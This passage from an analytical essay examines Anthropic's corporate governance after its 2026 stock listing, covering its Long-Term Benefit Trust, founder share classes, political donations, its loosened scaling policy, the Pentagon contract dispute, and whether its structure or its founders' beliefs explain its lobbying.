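| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share that new stock cannot dilute. Its votes count in electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

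This blocks the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales feared. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the votes. The founders get this protection without owning much of the company. Before the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, which weakens their personal reason to fight a costly rule. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price reported by the Associated Press. If a safety rule reduced the company's value by 1 percent, a founder would lose about $200 million on paper, but only $40 million of that would come from the stock they intend to keep. The causes they plan to support would lose the rest,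 so the founders still have a charitable reason to care about the share price, as OpenAI's Foundation does.

Suppliers have influence that does not depend on votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A rule that delayed Anthropic's releases could make those targets harder to meet. Google and Anthropic also disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. There is no sign that Google has used its funding to influence Anthropic's politics.

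### How the trust could end

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could terminate the trust, and Fried and Reiter expected this to keep the trustees careful. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

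*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, examined the company's charter in force that October. The charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and large majorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. It gave stockholders no way to override the trust if it refused, so loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

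Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement later that month as exhibits to the prospectus. These exhibits presumably state the exact vote required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the most important point about the new arrangement, which is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust therefore faces less of a threat from outside investors and more of one from the people it is supposed to supervise.

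The employees' role is a safeguard, since the founders apparently cannot remove the trust's power alone. But employees do not always side with the people guarding a mission, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Someone who left for a rival in protest would therefore lose their vote.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of either special share. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Once Class F lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace them. These measures protect the charter's purpose, but that purpose leaves directors wide discretion over lobbying, as it does at any Delaware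 public benefit corporation.

### Who decides the company's political positions

Anthropic's board has legal authority over the company's political positions and can leave most of them to executives. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees cannot veto a letter to a governor or a political donation, but they can advise against either and can replace a majority of the board if the directors ignore them.

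That majority has existed in practice for much less time than the trust has. The trust apparently filled its fourth seat only on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. According to loops, that left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted Amodei and his allies on a political question for most of 2026.

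The trustees' independence from the founders is also uncertain. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may already have shared their views, and current trustees elect their successors.

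By late October, the four serving trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds could still judge whether the company was lobbying honestly, but they might rely on its executives to explain what a safety bill would do.

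There is no public record of the trust shaping a lobbying decision. Anthropic says the trust advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, which could include advice on legislation. The trust must also receive advance notice of some actions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares, neither of which involves politics. The lack of a record does not prove that the trust has had no influence, because private advice would not appear in one and executives might avoid positions they expect the trustees to dislike.

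The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue over Anthropic's balancing duty as a PBC. Before it, they needed a 2 percent stake, which would have been worth $30 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Listed companies have a $2 million threshold, so about 24,000 shares at the offer price are now enough. But such a suit is no easier to win, and most investors would have more reason to challenge Anthropic for supporting a costly rule than for opposing one.

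### Political money

Anthropic has reportedly given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic itself announced the first $20 million in February 2026. The total is harder to confirm because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of group that generally does not have to name its donors. The reported total is more than the $25 million that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future.

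The $40 million was a large sum for an election, but Anthropic could easily afford it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $40 million in a little over five hours. The spending probably hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, since it put the company in open conflict with allies of an administration that buys its products and regulates its industry.

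Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. This gift is easier to verify because super PACs must disclose their donors.

Amodei gave his own money, so the company's donation is better evidence of how legal form affects lobbying. Anthropic's directors could defend the donation as serving the purpose in the company's charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But a conventional corporation's board could have defended the same gift as a way to build public trust in its products.

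### Calls to slow frontier development

In 2026 Anthropic also called for a way to slow the development of the most capable AI models, an idea known as "pacing the frontier", but it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, and will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

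The condition has a sound rationale. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a less careful rival and stops work for six months, the rival takes the lead and the dangerous model arrives three months later than it otherwise would have. If both companies stop for six months, the model arrives six months later and Anthropic keeps its lead. A collective pause therefore improves safety more and does less harm to Anthropic's competitive position. The same reasoning suits a company that wants to appear willing to stop but expects its rivals never to agree.

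Anthropic applied similar reasoning in February 2026 when it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. In earlier versions, the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough. The new version removed that unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

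This is strong evidence that neither the trust nor the PBC form can hold the company to a burdensome commitment when competition increases. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, so the trustees probably knew about this one and either accepted it or failed to prevent it. Senator Scott Wiener had predicted this kind of pressure.

The loosening also makes Anthropic's support for an industry-wide rule somewhat more convincing, because a binding law would now restrict the company in ways that its own policy no longer does. While Anthropic's promise to stop was in place, such a law would mostly have placed new burdens on its rivals.

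Whether a slowdown would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals depends on the rival and the timing. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It would presumably still have to pay many of those bills during a pause. Google also spends heavily on AI, but it could pay for a pause with income from its search business. But a slowdown that began while Anthropic was ahead would make it harder for smaller developers to catch up.

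Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A rule that limited this work would threaten the plan. If Anthropic supported a detailed version of such a rule that limited its own research from the first day, it would be giving up much more than it has by supporting transparency laws.

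### The charge of self-interested regulation

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that only large, well-funded developers can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that the company was using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's SB 53, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many of them are its customers.

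The reply is fairly persuasive about small start-ups, but less so about companies just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 1.7 percent of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would spend less than 0.02 percent. Even a rule that imposes the same requirements on both companies would leave the smaller one at a disadvantage.

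The charge has more force for some positions than for others:

| Anthropic's position | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Require large developers to publish safety plans | Developers without such plans, since Anthropic already had one |
| Keep state laws until Congress passes a rigorous one | Developers operating in many states, especially those just above the size thresholds |
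| Restrict exports of advanced AI chips | Chip makers such as Nvidia, and Chinese AI developers |
| Slow frontier development across the industry | Leading developers, especially those with large computing bills and no other business |
| Refuse certain military uses of its own models | Anthropic |

Export controls fit the charge of self-interest best, because they weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost it little directly. They may also improve safety or national security, as Anthropic argues, but its support for them is weak evidence that it would make sacrifices. The evidence from its position on preemption is mixed. Anthropic must comply with state laws too, so a single weak federal law would be cheaper for it, but the saving would be trivial for a company its size.

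Only the last of these positions clearly burdens Anthropic more than it burdens any rival. In the first four, Anthropic is also requesting government action, so it gives up little unless the requests succeed. Its cautious approval of SB 1047 is still better evidence in one respect, because that was a specific bill close to becoming law.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice for a safety position arose from a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors,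 and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic was resisting a government demand, whereas most lobbying on safety rules concerns what companies must do. But the dispute shows what the company would risk for a restriction that its competitors did not have to adopt. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time and said the agreement included safeguards.

The eventual financial damage seems to have been modest. Going by Rijo's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. The contract's maximum value was roughly one day of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some customers may have left and others may have come because they admired the refusal, so total revenue cannot show how much the dispute cost. Anthropic's leaders could not have known in February that growth would be so fast, so they took a serious gamble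 when they risked losing the whole federal market and many contractors.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on policy could provoke a political backlash. This is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the dispute itself, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who later lose money, and lawyers tend to list unlikely dangers along with likely ones. But Anthropic had already experienced this kind of harm, and the warning made it harder for people who bought the stock to claim surprise if the company's positions provoked a backlash again.

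Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic presented itself to investors as a more ordinary company than it does in its statements to legislators. Investors who believed the prospectus may be less patient the next time the company gives up a lot of money by refusing to do something.

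### Structure or the founders' beliefs

Legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic's structure helps explain its refusal. They call Anthropic a "socially oriented for-profit" because its business exists mainly to carry out its mission and its trust governs without collecting profits. They say OpenAI became an "income-generating for-profit" when it restructured in 2025. Its Foundation now receives part of the business's value and spends it on charitable work.

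According to Eldar and Ørberg, the difference affects how each board can justify a controversial contract. OpenAI can present military revenue as money for curing diseases. Anthropic's trust has no charitable programme to fund from profits, so the company has to defend the contract itself as safe AI development. Anthropic's board can therefore justify refusing such a contract more easily than OpenAI's can, but has a harder time justifying accepting one.

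This account of the incentives is plausible, but the dates are evidence that the trust did not force the decision. In February 2026 the trust had apparently not yet filled its fourth seat, so the directors it had appointed were not a majority. The charter's purpose was in force throughout, but it would have allowed the board to accept the contract, since directors could reasonably have argued that a careful company working with the military was safer than a careless one.

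OpenAI's lobbying record is also a problem for the theory. Eldar and Ørberg say that OpenAI, too, was a socially oriented for-profit before October 2025, but it has supported more safety bills since then than before. If the distinction explained lobbying as well as defence contracts, OpenAI's support for such bills should have fallen.

The founders' beliefs explain more of the record. The founders were concerned about safety before the trust existed, and they designed the company around that concern. On this account, their beliefs led to both the structure and the political positions, which is a selection effect. Muchin Goldblatt explains the Pentagon dispute in much the same way.

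The structure may still matter because it protects those convictions from investors. Amodei could not easily have kept control with about 2 percent of an ordinary company, and stockholders might have replaced him after a costly quarrel with the government. But founder control protects any belief a founder holds. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Meta has resisted several rules that Anthropic accepted.

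A disagreement between the trust and the founders would help show whether Anthropic's legal form or its founders' views explain its lobbying. If executives decided to fight a strong safety bill and the trust replaced directors to stop them, legal form would have changed the company's lobbying. A slower test will come when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. If the company's positions then stayed the same under new executives, that would be better evidence that the structure matters than anything in its record so far.

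### The first weeks as a listed company

Anthropic had been a public company for just over two weeks by early December 2026. Its shares rose 17 percent on their first day, the Associated Press reported, and by December 4 were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune. The trust and the founders' control evidently did not deter investors. They have not yet had to respond to a decision that cost them money for the sake of safety, though The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years asking them for patience as it burns through billions of dollars.

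Anthropic has continued to discuss slowing frontier development since the listing. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A regulator who relied on that threshold alone could miss many capable models, including Anthropic's own. The disclosure is mild evidence of good faith, although it does not commit the company to any limit.

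Anthropic may soon face a more demanding test. In its amended prospectus of November 2, the company warned that it might "imminently" reach the point its scaling policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI. Rijo reports that reaching that point would trigger extra safety rules. The company can still revise the policy, as it did in February. Its first federal lobbying report to cover any time as a listed company is due in January 2027.
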